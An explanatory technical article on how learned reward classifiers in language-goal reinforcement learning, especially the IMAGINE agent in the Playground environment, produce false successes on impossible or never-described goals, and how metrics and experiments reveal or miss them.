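# False successes in learned rewards for impossible or never-described language goals

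## Language goals, reward classifiers and what counts as a false success

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, or episodes, it adjusts its policy, the rule that picks its actions, to collect more reward. In the textbook case, an engineer writes one reward function for one task, such as winning at Go. Since the late 2010s, many researchers have trained agents on goals expressed in words. The policy takes a sentence such as "grasp the red cat" as input along with the state, and a single network learns to pursue many such goals.

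An engineer can test whether a robot's hand has reached a target point by measuring a distance and comparing it with a tolerance. No comparable formula covers every sentence an agent might be given as a goal, so some researchers train a second network, the reward classifier, to check whether the goal has been achieved. The classifier takes a state s and a goal g in words and outputs R(s, g), which is 1 for "achieved" and 0 for "not achieved". Some versions take a whole trajectory, the record of states and actions in an episode, instead of a single state. The agent trains on these outputs as its rewards, so a wrong 1 rewards a failure, and the agent goes on to practise whatever produced it. This problem arises with sentences that were missing from the classifier's training data, some of which describe things that no agent could do.

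### Agents that set their own goals

*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) uses "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "end", to describe agents that generate their own goals and learning signals. Many other agents understand language but only follow instructions. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) does not consider these agents truly autotelic because they do not set their own goals.

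The survey by Colas and colleagues defines a goal as a pair, g = (z_g, R_g). Here z_g is a compact code for the goal, which for language goals is a vector that a network computes from the sentence, and R_g is a function that measures whether the agent has achieved the goal. Because the success test is part of the goal, the agent has no measure of achievement other than R_g's output. Judging a success false therefore requires a standard from outside the agent, which consists of the environment's rules and the ordinary reading of the sentence.

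The classifier's training data can come from a social partner, a person or program that watches the agent and describes what it has just achieved. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) presents IMAGINE, an agent that learned from a scripted partner. The partner gives no orders and no rewards. When it outputs "you grasp red door", the agent stores the final state as a positive example of the goal "grasp red door". If the partner does not mention a goal the agent has heard before, the agent infers that the goal was not achieved and stores the final state as a negative example of it.

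In each episode, the agent picks either a sentence it has heard or one it has composed by recombining familiar words (an imagined goal). It then acts, and the partner describes the result. The classifier periodically retrains on the growing set of examples, and the policy trains on stored experience with rewards from the classifier.

The loop usually includes hindsight relabelling, which means reusing a past trajectory as practice for a goal other than the one the agent was pursuing. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hockey shot that misses the net on the right but still shows how to score if the net were further to the right. The technique is still used, and *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025) builds three variants of it. In the original version, a known formula maps every state to a goal that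 holds in that state, so the substitute goal is true by construction. That guarantee is lost when goals are sentences and a learned classifier has to determine whether they hold, so a false success can enter training for a goal the agent never tried to reach.

### Four kinds of never-described goal

A never-described goal is one for which the reward classifier received no labelled example, positive or negative. The inferred negatives do not supply any, because they cover only goals the agent has already heard from its partner. Never-described goals have little else in common, and the correct classifier output differs from one to another.

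Some goals are possible but never described, and these are the reason for letting an agent imagine goals. In Playground, the simulated two-dimensional world of the IMAGINE experiments, animals grow when the agent brings them food or water, and plants grow when it brings them water. The partner describes animals growing but never mentions plants growing. "Grow a plant" is still a valid goal, and the classifier should output 1 when a plant has grown and 0 otherwise.

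"Grow a lamp" is just as well formed, and a learner that had only ever grown animals might sensibly try it, but no sequence of actions makes a lamp grow in Playground. The reward classifier's correct output is therefore 0 in every state, even after the agent has carried water to the lamp.

Other sentences contradict themselves or break the grammar, such as "go left right". An agent that composes goals by swapping one word for another will produce some of these. The correct output is again always 0, though more by convention, since the sentence describes nothing that could be true. Whether a goal is achievable can also be unclear. Colas and colleagues list "go right top" among IMAGINE's grammatical but unachievable goals because the environment has a zone named "top right" and none named "right top", but most people would accept the top right corner. Whether a classifier that outputs 1 there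 has made an error depends on who wrote the list, and any error rate for such goals depends on similar choices.

Finally, a goal can be impossible only in the present scene: "grasp a cat" when there is no cat. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, built a text environment, Little-Zoo, in which such cases are common. They define a goal as an instruction together with a starting scene, and they set the proportion of impossible goals at 80%. Some of these are easy to spot, like "grasp rabbit" in a scene with a bookshelf, a desk, a baby lion and a baby cow. Others require tracing a recipe backwards. A baby coyote grows only if the agent feeds it a grown herbivore, the herbivore needs a grown plant, and the plant needs water, so "grow coyote" fails in a scene that has water and a baby cow but no seed. ("Grow desk" also appears in their list, but it belongs with the lamp, because no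 scene would make it possible.)

Little-Zoo's success function is part of the environment, so it always returns 0 for an impossible goal, and the agent only wastes time pursuing it. A learned classifier can mistakenly reward the agent for such a goal.

Whether "grasp a cat" counts as a never-described goal in a room without a cat depends on whether the goal includes the scene. If the goal is only the sentence, the classifier may have been trained on hundreds of examples of it, including negatives from rooms without cats, and should classify it correctly. If the scene is included, the combination may be new. IMAGINE partly avoids this problem because the partner adds the necessary objects to the scene once the agent has picked a goal, but hindsight relabelling can still pair the cat sentence with a trajectory from another room.

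### Counting the errors

For any one goal, a classifier's judgement of a trajectory falls into one of four cells.

| | Goal achieved | Goal not achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier outputs 1 | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Classifier outputs 0 | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) compared the two errors in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* and found that false positives harmed learning far more than false negatives did.

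Precision, TP / (TP + FP), is the share of reported successes that are real. Recall, TP / (TP + FN), is the share of real successes that the classifier labels as successes. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, or 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). The false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), is the share of real failures that the classifier labels as successes. The IMAGINE paper also uses "precision" for the fraction of imagined goals that an agent could achieve. That quantity describes the goals, not the classifier's accuracy, so "achievable share" is a clearer name for it.

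F1 is a popular summary because it punishes a classifier that buys recall with a flood of false alarms. For an impossible goal it is useless. Here are some invented numbers for 1,000 trajectories per column:

| | "Grow a plant" | "Grow a lamp", good classifier | "Grow a lamp", bad classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| False negatives | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| False positives | 40 | 1 | 900 |
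| True negatives | 860 | 999 | 100 |
| Precision | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Recall | 0.80 | undefined | undefined |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |
| False positive rate | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.90 |

The goal of growing a lamp is never achieved, so there are no true positives and every reported success is false. Precision is 0 whether a classifier makes one false positive or 900. Recall is 0/0, and *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (2023) treats it as ill-defined whenever there are no actual positives. F1, calculated from counts, is also 0 after any false positive, so it doesn't distinguish a good classifier from a bad one. A classifier with no false positives has no F1 score, because the formula gives 0/0.

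This happens because F1 ignores true negatives. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, points out that their number can change arbitrarily without affecting F1. For an impossible goal, true negatives are the only correct answers. The false positive rate does count them, so it separates the two lamp classifiers.

Pooling the goals before computing F1 only partly fixes the problem. Combining the plant column with the bad lamp column lowers F1 to 0.14, while combining it with the good one leaves F1 at 0.72. The pooled score therefore reflects performance on the lamps, but its value depends on how many lamp trajectories the experimenter included. If the test set holds only possible goals, a natural choice for measuring generalisation, F1 can be excellent even when the classifier reports success on every lamp.

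The false positive rate depends on the decision threshold, the score above which a classifier outputs 1. Lowering the threshold produces more positives and usually more false ones (*Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning*, 2023). For an impossible goal, a higher threshold can only help, but the same threshold usually has to serve possible goals too, where raising it reduces recall.

The false-success rate per episode can be much higher than the rate per state. Gaven and colleagues count an episode as a success if any state in it satisfies the goal, which is harmless when the success function is correct. But if a classifier errs on 1% of states, and the errors are independent, this rule would produce a false success in about 40% of failed 50-step episodes (1 − 0.99^50). Errors tend to cluster in neighbouring states, so the real figure would probably be lower, but still well above 1%.

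The failures also change during training. The policy moves towards whatever earns reward, so a rate that looks small on random behaviour may be much larger on the agent's final behaviour.

### Why the classifier errs on goals it has no examples for

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, call the general phenomenon "reward delusions". Human labels are expensive and cover only a fraction of the possible states. Away from the labelled states, a learned reward can be badly wrong, and policies tend to exploit errors that increase their reward. A never-described goal also takes the classifier outside its labelled data. Even if the state is familiar, the classifier has never had a label for that state paired with that sentence, so its output depends on what it learned from similar sentences.

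Labelled examples of similar sentences often don't determine how a classifier will judge a new one. Suppose that all the labelled examples of "grow" concern animals, and that in every positive example the agent has brought food or water to the animal and the animal has become larger. A network can fit these labels equally well by checking for the change in size or by checking that a supply has reached the object. The two rules agree on animals, so no amount of animal data will distinguish them. But when water reaches the lamp, the lamp stays the same size, and a classifier that has learned the supply rule outputs 1. "Go left right" could go wrong more simply, if the network responds to "left" and the word after it has little effect on the output.

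A reward classifier with outputs 0 and 1 also cannot indicate that a sentence makes no sense or lies outside its training data. It must output 0 or 1 for "grow a lamp", just as it does for "grow a lion".

Outputting 0 for anything never described would stop the false successes, but it would also make imagined goals pointless, because the agent would get no reward for growing a plant. The extrapolation needed to reward plant goals also produces false successes on lamp goals, and the sentence alone does not show which case is which. Xu and Denil similarly argue that an agent's unlabelled trajectories include both successes and failures, so a classifier trained to treat them all as failures learns to give real successes low scores.

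### When the partner leaves something out

A partner that omits valid descriptions causes the opposite error. If the agent grasps a red cat, a goal it has heard of before, and the partner doesn't mention it, the rule for inferring negatives labels the success as a failure. Enough such labels will push the classifier towards false negatives on "grasp red cat". The partner in the IMAGINE experiments is exhaustive by default: it gives every valid description it can for each episode, which avoids the problem. When Colas and colleagues relaxed that assumption, the partner gave one positive and one negative description per episode, so the system no longer had to infer negatives from missing descriptions.

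A partner who describes more can easily fix omissions of this kind. The classifier can learn about "grow a plant", for example, as soon as somebody mentions a plant that has grown. More description does not help with "grow a lamp", because a partner who accurately reports everything the agent achieves will never mention growing a lamp. The classifier therefore gets neither a positive example nor an inferred negative, and it gets a label for this goal only if someone names the goal and states that it did not happen.

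## How the IMAGINE agent's classifier judges goals nobody described

The IMAGINE experiments let us follow a never-described goal through a reward classifier in some detail, because their world, Playground, is small, the classifier has only a few parts, and Colas and colleagues published every sentence the agent can make up.

### A world with 256 goals

Playground is a flat square, 2.4 units wide, and the agent starts every episode in the middle. At each step it moves by up to 0.15 units along each axis and opens or closes its gripper. Each scene contains three objects drawn from 32 types: ten animals, ten plants, ten pieces of furniture and two supplies (water and food). Every object is some shade of red, blue or green. The agent can pick up any of them.

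The agent receives the scene as a list of numbers, not an image. The list gives the position of the agent's hand, the state of its gripper, and each object's type, position, colour, size and whether the hand is holding it. A second list records how much each of these numbers has changed since the episode began. Judging whether an object grew requires the second list, because objects start at different sizes and a large dog may have started out large.

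A short grammar defines the achievable goals. "Go" takes one of nine zones, such as "bottom left". "Grasp" takes a colour or "any", followed by an object type or a category, as in "grasp red cat" or "grasp any furniture". "Grow" works the same way but only with living things. Both verbs also have a form that mentions only a colour, such as "grasp any blue thing". Colas and colleagues put the total at 256. (Their word lists actually multiply out to 255, which makes no practical difference.)

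The social partner has descriptions for 192 of these goals. The other 64 are test goals, which the agent can achieve but the partner never describes.

| What is new about the test goals | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar colour with a familiar object, never paired before | 4 | "grasp red tree" |
| The word "flower", which the partner never uses | 8 | "grasp blue flower" |
| Grasping, with the category "animal" | 4 | "grasp any animal" |
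| Grasping, with flies | 4 | "grasp green fly" |
| Growing, with plants or "living thing" | 44 | "grow any cactus" |

### Composing goals by swapping words

The agent makes up new goals by swapping words in sentences it already knows. This method draws on construction grammar, a school of linguistics that treats language as a set of patterns with open slots.

The program first looks for known goals that differ in exactly one word. Suppose it has kept "grasp red lion" as a template. "Grow red lion" differs from the template only in the verb, so the program puts "grasp" and "grow" in a set of equivalent words. "Grasp green tree" differs in two words, so it adds no equivalence and becomes a second template. When a later comparison links a new word to one already in a set, the program adds the new word to that set.

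Once it has these sets, the program replaces one word at a time in each template with each of that word's equivalents. Replacing "grasp" in "grasp green tree" gives "grow green tree", which is one of the 44 test goals about growing. The program discards any sentence the agent already knows and keeps the rest as imagined goals.

The comparison uses only the words in each sentence. "Grasp red lion" and "grasp red door" differ in one word, so it treats "lion" and "door" as equivalent, and a template like "grow red lion" then produces "grow red door". "Any" and "red" also become equivalent, which turns "grasp any blue thing" into "grasp red blue thing". The direction words all end up in one set, so "go top left" can become "go right left".

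The order in which the agent learns its sentences also affects which new ones the program makes, because it swaps words only in templates, and a sentence becomes a template only if it differs from every earlier template by at least two words. This may explain why the published list has six two-colour sentences with "grasp" but only two with "grow".

### The 136 imagined sentences

Run on all 192 described goals, the method produces 136 new sentences.

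| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Test goals | 56 | "grow any cactus", "grasp red tree" |
| "Grow" with furniture or a supply | 56 | "grow red lamp", "grow any water" |
| "Go" with a zone name the grammar lacks | 12 | "go left top", "go center bottom" |
| Ill-formed or contradictory | 12 | "go left right", "grasp red blue thing" |

The 56 test goals are the full 64 minus the eight about flowers, which the agent cannot compose because it doesn't know the word "flower". Colas and colleagues classify the other 80 sentences as unachievable.

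That makes the achievable share 56 out of 136, or 41.2%, which is the figure in an earlier version of the paper. The final version gives 45% without explaining the difference. The later figure may leave one of the two groups of twelve sentences out of the total, which would give 45.2%.

The twelve odd "go" sentences are also the ones on the list that may not be impossible. Four, such as "go left top" and "go right top", only reverse a valid zone name. The other eight combine "center" with a side, and most people would take "go center top" to mean the middle of the top edge. These twelve goals are "impossible" only in the sense that the partner never uses their wording. Counting the four reversals as achievable raises the share to 44%, and counting all twelve raises it to 50%.

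When the partner adds the objects a goal needs to the scene, it includes a supply if the goal starts with "grow". A reviewer of Colas and colleagues' paper asked what happens when the goal is impossible. The published rule depends only on the goal's wording, so "grow red lamp" should produce a scene with a red lamp, a supply and one random object. The rule does not cover "grasp red blue thing", because no object matches that description.

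### From a sentence to a 0 or a 1

The classifier first turns the sentence into a vector of 100 numbers using an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a summary forward. One more layer turns this vector into an attention vector, α, whose entries all lie between 0 and 1.

The classifier then processes the three objects separately. For object i it assembles a vector s_i from the features of the hand, the features of that object and the changes in both since the episode began. By the paper's feature list that comes to 84 numbers, and α has the same length. The classifier multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, an operation written ⊙. Where α is near 1 the feature passes through, and where it is near 0 the feature disappears. A network f, the same one for every object, converts the product into a probability that this object satisfies the goal. If any object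 does, the whole scene counts as a success:

R(s, g) = OR( f(s₁ ⊙ α), f(s₂ ⊙ α), f(s₃ ⊙ α) )

The OR is a small network that Colas and colleagues trained in advance to output 1 whenever the highest of the three probabilities exceeds 0.5. They used a network because training must pass corrections back through the OR to the language encoder, and an ordinary logical OR would block them.

The sentence affects the result only through α, so two sentences with the same attention vector get the same output in every scene, even if their meanings differ. In plots from one trained agent, α let through the change in the object's size for "grow" goals and the hand's vertical position for "go top". For goals about dogs, it suppressed the "dog" entry and let through the entries for other types. A dog then leaves almost nothing in the type entries, while any other object leaves a nonzero value that f can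 treat as a mismatch.

Each calculation of f covers the hand and only one object. Karch, Colas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Deep Sets for Generalization in RL* that this design cannot use relations between objects. The restriction happens to remove one source of false positives. The classifier cannot learn to judge "grow" by whether a supply has arrived, because no calculation includes the positions of both the lamp and the water. The closest substitute it can use is whether the hand is touching the lamp.

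Colas and colleagues compared this modular classifier with a flat one, which applies the attention vector to the whole scene at once. The flat classifier could learn the supply rule, but it also has to learn what "red" means separately for each of the three object positions in its input.

### What the classifier learns from

Most goals fail in most scenes, so successes are scarce among the final states labeled by the partner's descriptions. When Karch and colleagues first trained the classifier on 50,000 trajectories from an agent acting at random, the classifier performed poorly because some goals had too few positive examples. IMAGINE's own training uses batches of 512 examples that include every known goal, with positives making up 20% of the examples for each description.

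Raising the share of positives makes the classifier more likely to output 1. Suppose a goal holds in 1% of final states but in 20% of a training batch. The classifier should then assign a probability of 0.5 to any state that is four times as common among successes as among failures, although in the original data such a state would be a success only about 4% of the time. This rarely matters for described goals, since it is usually clear whether the dog has grown. For a sentence without any examples, the evidence may be much weaker, and the shift toward 1 could produce false positives.

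The classifier retrains every 1,200 episodes. Each round ends once F1 on a held-out sample of recent examples has not improved for ten passes. The sample contains only known goals, so a round can end while the classifier is still badly wrong about lamps.

The classifier gets no labels, positive or negative, for an imagined goal such as "grow red lamp". The policy practises the goal using the classifier's outputs as rewards, but the classifier does not train on those outputs.

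Related sentences provide some indirect evidence. For example, the partner describes the goal "Grow any red thing." If the agent brings water to a red lamp and nothing red grows, the final state becomes a negative example of that goal, so the classifier can learn that a watered red lamp is a failure under a very similar sentence. A grown red cactus should likewise be a positive example, so the classifier may get some evidence about growing plants even though the partner never names one.

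The classifier also helps choose which goals the policy practises in hindsight. For each stored step, the program uses it to check 40 candidate goals. Half of the time, the program then picks a goal that the classifier marks as achieved, if there is one. A false positive makes a goal more likely to be picked. If the candidates come evenly from the 192 described and 136 imagined goals, about ten of the 40 are on the unachievable list. If, for illustration, the false positive rate were 5% and errors were independent, about 40% of these sets of 40 would include at least one unachievable goal marked as achieved.

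### Three sentences worked through

Colas and colleagues did not publish the classifier's outputs for individual unachievable goals. The architecture still allows some informed guesses.

For the goal **"Grow red lamp"**, the language encoder was trained on "grow" with animals and on "red lamp" with "grasp". If it combines them properly, α lets through the size change and sets up the checks for colour and type. The red lamp passes both checks, but its size change is always zero. The network f was trained on many examples of animals that stayed the same size and were labelled as failures, so its output for the lamp should be low, and the classifier probably judges this goal correctly.

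A false positive could still come from another object. The random object in the scene might be a red dog, which grows if the agent feeds it. Only the type check then prevents the classifier from accepting a grown dog as a grown lamp. This check may be weak, judging by a two-dimensional map that Colas and colleagues drew of one agent's sentence codes. The codes grouped mainly by verb and then by colour, and object types barely showed. Such a map discards a lot of detail, and the classifier could not score well on described goals without some information about type. But none of those goals combines "grow" with furniture.

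**"Grasp red blue thing"** is impossible because each object has only one colour, so the correct output is always 0. The agent can easily grasp an object, which means the classifier's answer depends entirely on colour. No described sentence contains two colours, so training doesn't determine whether α requires both or accepts red alone, blue alone, or either. Only requiring both would prevent false rewards. If α accepts red, the agent is rewarded whenever it picks up a red object, which it has already learned to do.

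The goal "go left right" concerns only the hand's position, which is part of the input for all three objects, so f should give nearly the same answer for each. The entries of α can shrink the horizontal position but cannot reverse its sign, so the encoder has to distinguish "go left" from "go right" by letting through different combinations of features. "Go left right" may produce a combination that no described sentence does, and the classifier could output 1 on the left, on the right, on both sides or nowhere. If it outputs 1 at the left edge, which is only eight full steps from the starting point, the agent can earn the reward in almost every episode.

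The same reasoning suggests that the classifier outputs 1 for "go left top" when the agent is in the top left corner. Most people would call that correct, but it would count as a false positive against the published list.

These guesses suggest that the twelve ill-formed sentences will cause more trouble than the 56 about growing furniture and supplies. To report a false success at growing a lamp, the classifier must miss that the lamp's size hasn't changed or mistake another object's growth for the lamp's. The ill-formed sentences have no such physical requirement, and misreading one can turn it into a goal the agent already achieves.

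### What the published scores cover

Colas and colleagues tested the modular and flat classifiers separately from policy learning, using 50,000 trajectories from a trained agent. They trained the classifiers on final states and tested them on states from any point in other episodes.

| Classifier | F1 on described goals | F1 on test goals |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | 0.98 ± 0.02 | 0.64 ± 0.22 |
| Flat | 0.60 ± 0.10 | 0.22 ± 0.05 |

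The flat classifier was too inaccurate to train a policy even on described goals, so the remaining experiments all use the modular one. Its score of 0.98 means it makes few errors on goals it has examples of, even in new scenes. The 0.64 is harder to interpret because a classifier could get that score either by reporting no false successes but missing 53% of real ones, or by catching every real success but being wrong in 53% of the successes it reports. The second classifier would reward the agent for many failures, and the published average does not distinguish between the two.

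The papers report results by type of generalisation only as curves and brief descriptions. Colas and colleagues found that a classifier trained alongside the policy generalised well on four of the five types after about 25,000 episodes. The exception was "flower", because an unfamiliar word disturbs the code for the whole sentence. Karch and colleagues were less positive about the same design, as the classifier seemed to generalise less well than the policy, especially on new colour pairings and on flies. Both papers caution that the test trajectories came from a different policy, so the scores may not reflect accuracy on the states that the learning agent visits.

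Goals about growing plants may account for much of the drop from 0.98 to 0.64. Karch and colleagues tested a variant that takes objects in pairs, and it reached 0.94 on eleven of the held-out grasping goals, none of them about flowers. If the original classifier did equally well on the twelve test goals that involve neither flowers nor growing plants, and scored 0 on the eight flower goals, the 44 plant goals would have to average about 0.67 to give 0.64 overall. Any success on the flower goals would lower that figure. The estimate is rough because the two classifiers differ, but the plant goals are the possible goals that most resemble "grow red lamp".

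Colas and colleagues do not report a false positive rate on unachievable goals. All 64 test goals are achievable, so the 0.64 does not measure that rate. They could have measured it easily and without labeling, since every correct output is 0. They only needed to run the classifier on the stored trajectories with the 56 sentences about growing furniture and supplies and the 12 ill-formed ones, and count how often it output 1.

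## What practising impossible goals did to the IMAGINE agent

Colas and colleagues measured how agents behaved after practising impossible goals. Agents that imagined goals succeeded in 76% of their attempts at the 64 test goals, compared with 51% for agents that practised only the goals their partner had described. Imagining goals made almost no difference to success on the described goals.

Imagination helped only when the policy had the same modular design as the reward classifier. A flat policy scored 15% with imagination and 17% without it, even though its rewards came from the modular classifier.

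### How impossible goals enter practice

An agent can pick an impossible goal as its target for an episode. In the main experiments, agents began imagining goals after 6,000 episodes, when the partner had already described nearly all of its 192 goals. From then on, half of the targets came from the imagined set. Since 80 of the 136 imagined sentences are on the unachievable list, nearly three in ten of these later episodes had a target from that list, or about 28,000 episodes in a run of 100,000.

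Impossible goals also enter the policy's training through hindsight relabelling, because half of the draws from the 40 candidate goals favour those the classifier marks as achieved. Without this preference, the policy would have almost only zero rewards to learn from, but the preference also selects the classifier's false positives.

Here is an invented example. Suppose that 4 of the 40 candidates are truly achieved, 20 are impossible, and the classifier has a false positive rate of 5% on the impossible ones and makes no other errors. On average it marks five goals as achieved, the four real ones and one impossible one. One in five "achieved" goals is then spurious, although the classifier is right about 95% of the impossible goals. (Twenty is a lot of impossible candidates. With ten, the spurious share would be one in nine.)

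The preference also leaves many of the classifier's correct zeros out of the agent's practice. If the program always drew from the 40 candidates at random, an impossible goal would earn a reward in 5% of the steps where it came up. When half of the draws favour "achieved" goals, impossible goals come up in those draws only if the classifier has made a mistake. In this example, that raises the share of an impossible goal's practice steps that earn a reward from 5% to about 29%.

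False rewards for impossible goals may still do little harm. The policy takes the goal as an input, so a false reward for "grasp red blue thing" mainly changes how it responds to that sentence, which nobody is likely to use. False rewards harm useful skills only if what the policy learns carries over to other sentences through the shared network, or if practising impossible goals takes time away from other goals.

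### Five ways of imagining goals

Colas and colleagues ran the standard word-swapping method and four variants ten times each to find out which properties of the imagined set matter.

The half-coverage variant randomly discards half the sentences the standard method produces. The variant with a lower achievable share keeps all of them and adds a random string of familiar words for each sentence that is not a test goal. An oracle variant imagines only test goals, including the eight about flowers. The last variant replaces every imagined goal with a random string of words.

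The fourth column below follows from the published shares and the rule that half of all targets are imagined.

| Variant | Test goals covered | Achievable share | Episodes aimed at unachievable goals | Success on test goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87% | 45% | 28% | Better than no imagination |
| Oracle | 100% | 100% | 0% | On a par with standard |
| Half coverage | 44% | 45% | 28% | Better than no imagination |
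| Lower achievable share | 87% | 30% | 35% | No significant difference from no imagination |
| Random sentences | about 0% | about 0% | about 50% | No significant difference from no imagination |

The standard variant generalised about as well as the oracle even though most of its imagined goals were unachievable. In every 10,000 episodes, the oracle variant targets each of its 64 goals about 78 times, while the standard one targets each of its 136 goals about 37 times. The oracle therefore practised each achievable goal about twice as often and no impossible ones, but showed no clear gain in generalisation. The comparison is slightly unfair to the oracle, because the classifier is inaccurate on flower goals and the agent could learn little from them.

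Covering only half of the goals worked because practice on some goals helped with others. On goals about growing plants, agents did about equally well whether or not they had imagined the goal, and in both cases they did better than agents without imagination. Such transfer is usually helpful, but false rewards could affect other goals in the same way.

The result for the lower achievable share is the main evidence that unachievable goals do harm. Colas and colleagues are suitably cautious when they write that lowering the share "seems to impede generalization", but the experiment doesn't support their stronger claim elsewhere that the ratio of meaningful goals determines generalisation performance. They compared each variant with a no-imagination baseline but report no direct test between the standard variant and the one with the lower share. One variant can differ significantly from a baseline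 while another does not, even if the two barely differ from each other.

It is also odd that cutting the share of achievable goals from 100% to 45% caused no measurable loss, while cutting it from 45% to 30% removed the significant gain, even though the second cut moved only about 7% of episodes from achievable to unachievable goals. There could be a threshold below 45%, or random strings could do more harm than sentences about growing lamps. With ten runs per variant, part of the drop may also be chance.

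Practising nonsense goals removed the benefit of imagining goals, but there is no sign that it damaged generalisation beyond that. The variant with random sentences spent about half of its episodes on nonsense, yet its success on test goals was not significantly different from that of agents without imagination. An earlier version of the paper includes four similar controls, and none of them differed significantly from agents without imagination either. Two used random strings of words, and two used random vectors resembling the codes of described goals.

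### What the agents spent their time on

Colas and colleagues also counted how often "interesting interactions", things an agent did that a person might take for goal-directed behaviour, occurred at the end of the last 600 episodes, whether or not the agent was aiming for them. The training set of interactions corresponds to described goals, the test set corresponds to test goals, and an "extra" set covers bringing water or food to furniture or to another supply, which achieves nothing in Playground.

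The lower-share and random-sentence variants both fell below agents without imagination on training interactions. Colas and colleagues attribute this to the agents spending episodes on meaningless goals, which left fewer for meaningful ones. This is the clearest harm from unachievable goals in the experiments, and it would occur even with a perfect classifier.

The oracle variant had the most test interactions. The half-coverage variant did better than the standard method, which surprised one of the paper's reviewers. Colas and colleagues suggest that an agent with fewer imagined goals practises each one more and masters it better. The lower-share variant also had significantly more test interactions than agents without imagination, so its agents did try out undescribed goals, but they weren't significantly more likely to succeed when tested on them.

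Extra interactions increased only in the variants that imagined goals outside the test set, not in the oracle variant, which never imagines growing a lamp.

Imaginative agents probably bring water to furniture more often because they practise goals like "grow red lamp", rather than because more water is available. About three quarters of the standard imagined goals start with "grow" and so come with a supply, compared with about a quarter of the described ones. An earlier version of the paper gives this as a reason why imaginative agents grew more animals. But about three quarters of the oracle's goals also start with "grow", so its agents had just as many supplies to carry.

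### Watering the furniture

According to the second version of the paper, when an agent tried to grow a piece of furniture, it brought water or food to it 35% of the time. About 16% of episodes have such a goal, so if the rate held throughout training, roughly one episode in 18 would have ended with the agent bringing water or food to furniture. In video captions on the project's website, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) call these goals "crazy" and note that growing furniture "does not work".

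The 35% is hard to interpret because the paper gives no figures over time. The agent could have been slowly losing the habit, or rewards could have been strengthening it.

The simplest explanation is that the policy was generalising from animals. It had learned to respond to "grow" by carrying a supply to the named object, and it did the same with a lamp. This explanation doesn't require a false reward. Agents also carried supplies to plants before they had practised any plant goals.

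The habit could survive thousands of unrewarded attempts because they don't teach the policy to do anything else. A policy of this kind improves by shifting towards actions for which a second network, the critic, predicts more reward. If nothing the agent does with a lamp earns a reward, the critic should eventually predict zero for every action, and training then doesn't favour one over another. Meanwhile, the agent continues to practise feeding animals, and because the network is shared, that practice can maintain the lamp habit.

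False rewards could also have kept the agent carrying water to the lamp, but this is less likely because the classifier cannot detect that water has reached a lamp. It is more likely to reward the agent by mistake for touching the lamp or growing a red dog nearby. An agent trained on those rewards would learn to hold the lamp or feed the dog, and carrying water to the lamp would only slow it down.

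Time wasted on unachievable goals could explain why the lower-share variant lost its advantage, though not why agents watered furniture. That variant aimed 35% of its episodes at unachievable goals and 15% at achievable imagined ones, compared with 28% and 22% for the standard method. False rewards could also explain the loss, because the variant gave the classifier more unachievable goals to misjudge.

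### What happened with plants

The best evidence about the classifier comes from plants, which grow only with water. Before they imagined any goals, agents asked to grow a plant brought it food and water equally often. Once they began practising plant goals, they gradually brought water more often, and their success rate on these goals rose above the 50% that bringing each equally often would allow.

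No one had told the agents that plants need water, and their only rewards for plant goals came from the classifier. Colas and colleagues attribute the change, which they call "behavioral adaptation", to the classifier generalising well. It outputs 1 when a plant has grown and 0 when the agent has brought food and the plant has stayed the same size.

One reviewer of Colas and colleagues' paper suggested that imagination helps because a reward model that generalises is easier to learn than a policy that does. The plant result fits this idea, because the reward model only has to recognise growth, which looks the same in a cactus as in a dog, while the policy has to learn what causes growth.

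The result is fairly direct evidence that the classifier can correctly output 0 for a never-described goal. If it had rewarded every attempt to grow a plant, agents would have had no reason to change their behaviour. We can't infer a false positive rate from the change, though, because a classifier that rewarded 90% of watered plants and 20% of those given food would also push the policy towards water.

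When the target is growing a plant, the partner adds water to the scene, so food is present only if the one random object happens to be food. If all 32 object types are equally likely, that happens in about 3% of these scenes. The agents may therefore have learned to bring water mainly from being rewarded for it, and only occasionally from bringing food and earning nothing. Relabelled episodes could supply more cases of plants with food, but the paper does not give their number. There is thus stronger evidence that the classifier rejected plants that had not grown than that it rejected plants that had just been fed.

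A lamp that has received water is much like a cactus that has received food, because both have been given a supply and neither has changed size. A classifier that rejects the cactus because it hasn't grown should therefore reject the lamp too. The plant result gives no similar reason to expect the classifier to reject ill-formed sentences like "go left right".

### Experiments that would settle it

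Some of the missing evidence would be easy to collect by asking agents that had never imagined a goal to grow furniture, just as they were asked to grow plants. If they also brought supplies about 35% of the time, generalisation from animals would be enough to explain the behaviour. If they did this much less often, something in the practice must have strengthened the behaviour.

One could also plot how often the agent waters lamps, starting when imagination begins. The rate should rise if the classifier rewards watering lamps, and stay flat or fall if it correctly outputs 0. Recording the classifier's outputs in the same episodes, and what the agent was doing whenever the output was 1, would also help. Rewards that came while the agent was holding the lamp or feeding a nearby dog would not explain the watering.

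One could separate the effect of false rewards from that of wasted time by overruling the classifier on impossible goals and setting their reward to 0. The agent would still spend the same number of episodes on them. Colas and colleagues avoided using true rewards in training because that made the program about 18 times slower, but sentences known to be impossible would need no calculation. If the lower-share variant regained its advantage under this change, false rewards had caused the loss. Otherwise, the likelier cause would be lost practice, which one could check by giving an agent only the oracle's goals but letting it target them in just 15% of episodes.

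### Is growing furniture useful play?

Colas and colleagues compare the agent's attempts to grow furniture to a child trying to feed a doll. They argue that "grow any door" is a sensible thing to try for an agent that has seen animals grow and does not yet know that doors can't, so they count these attempts as exploration.

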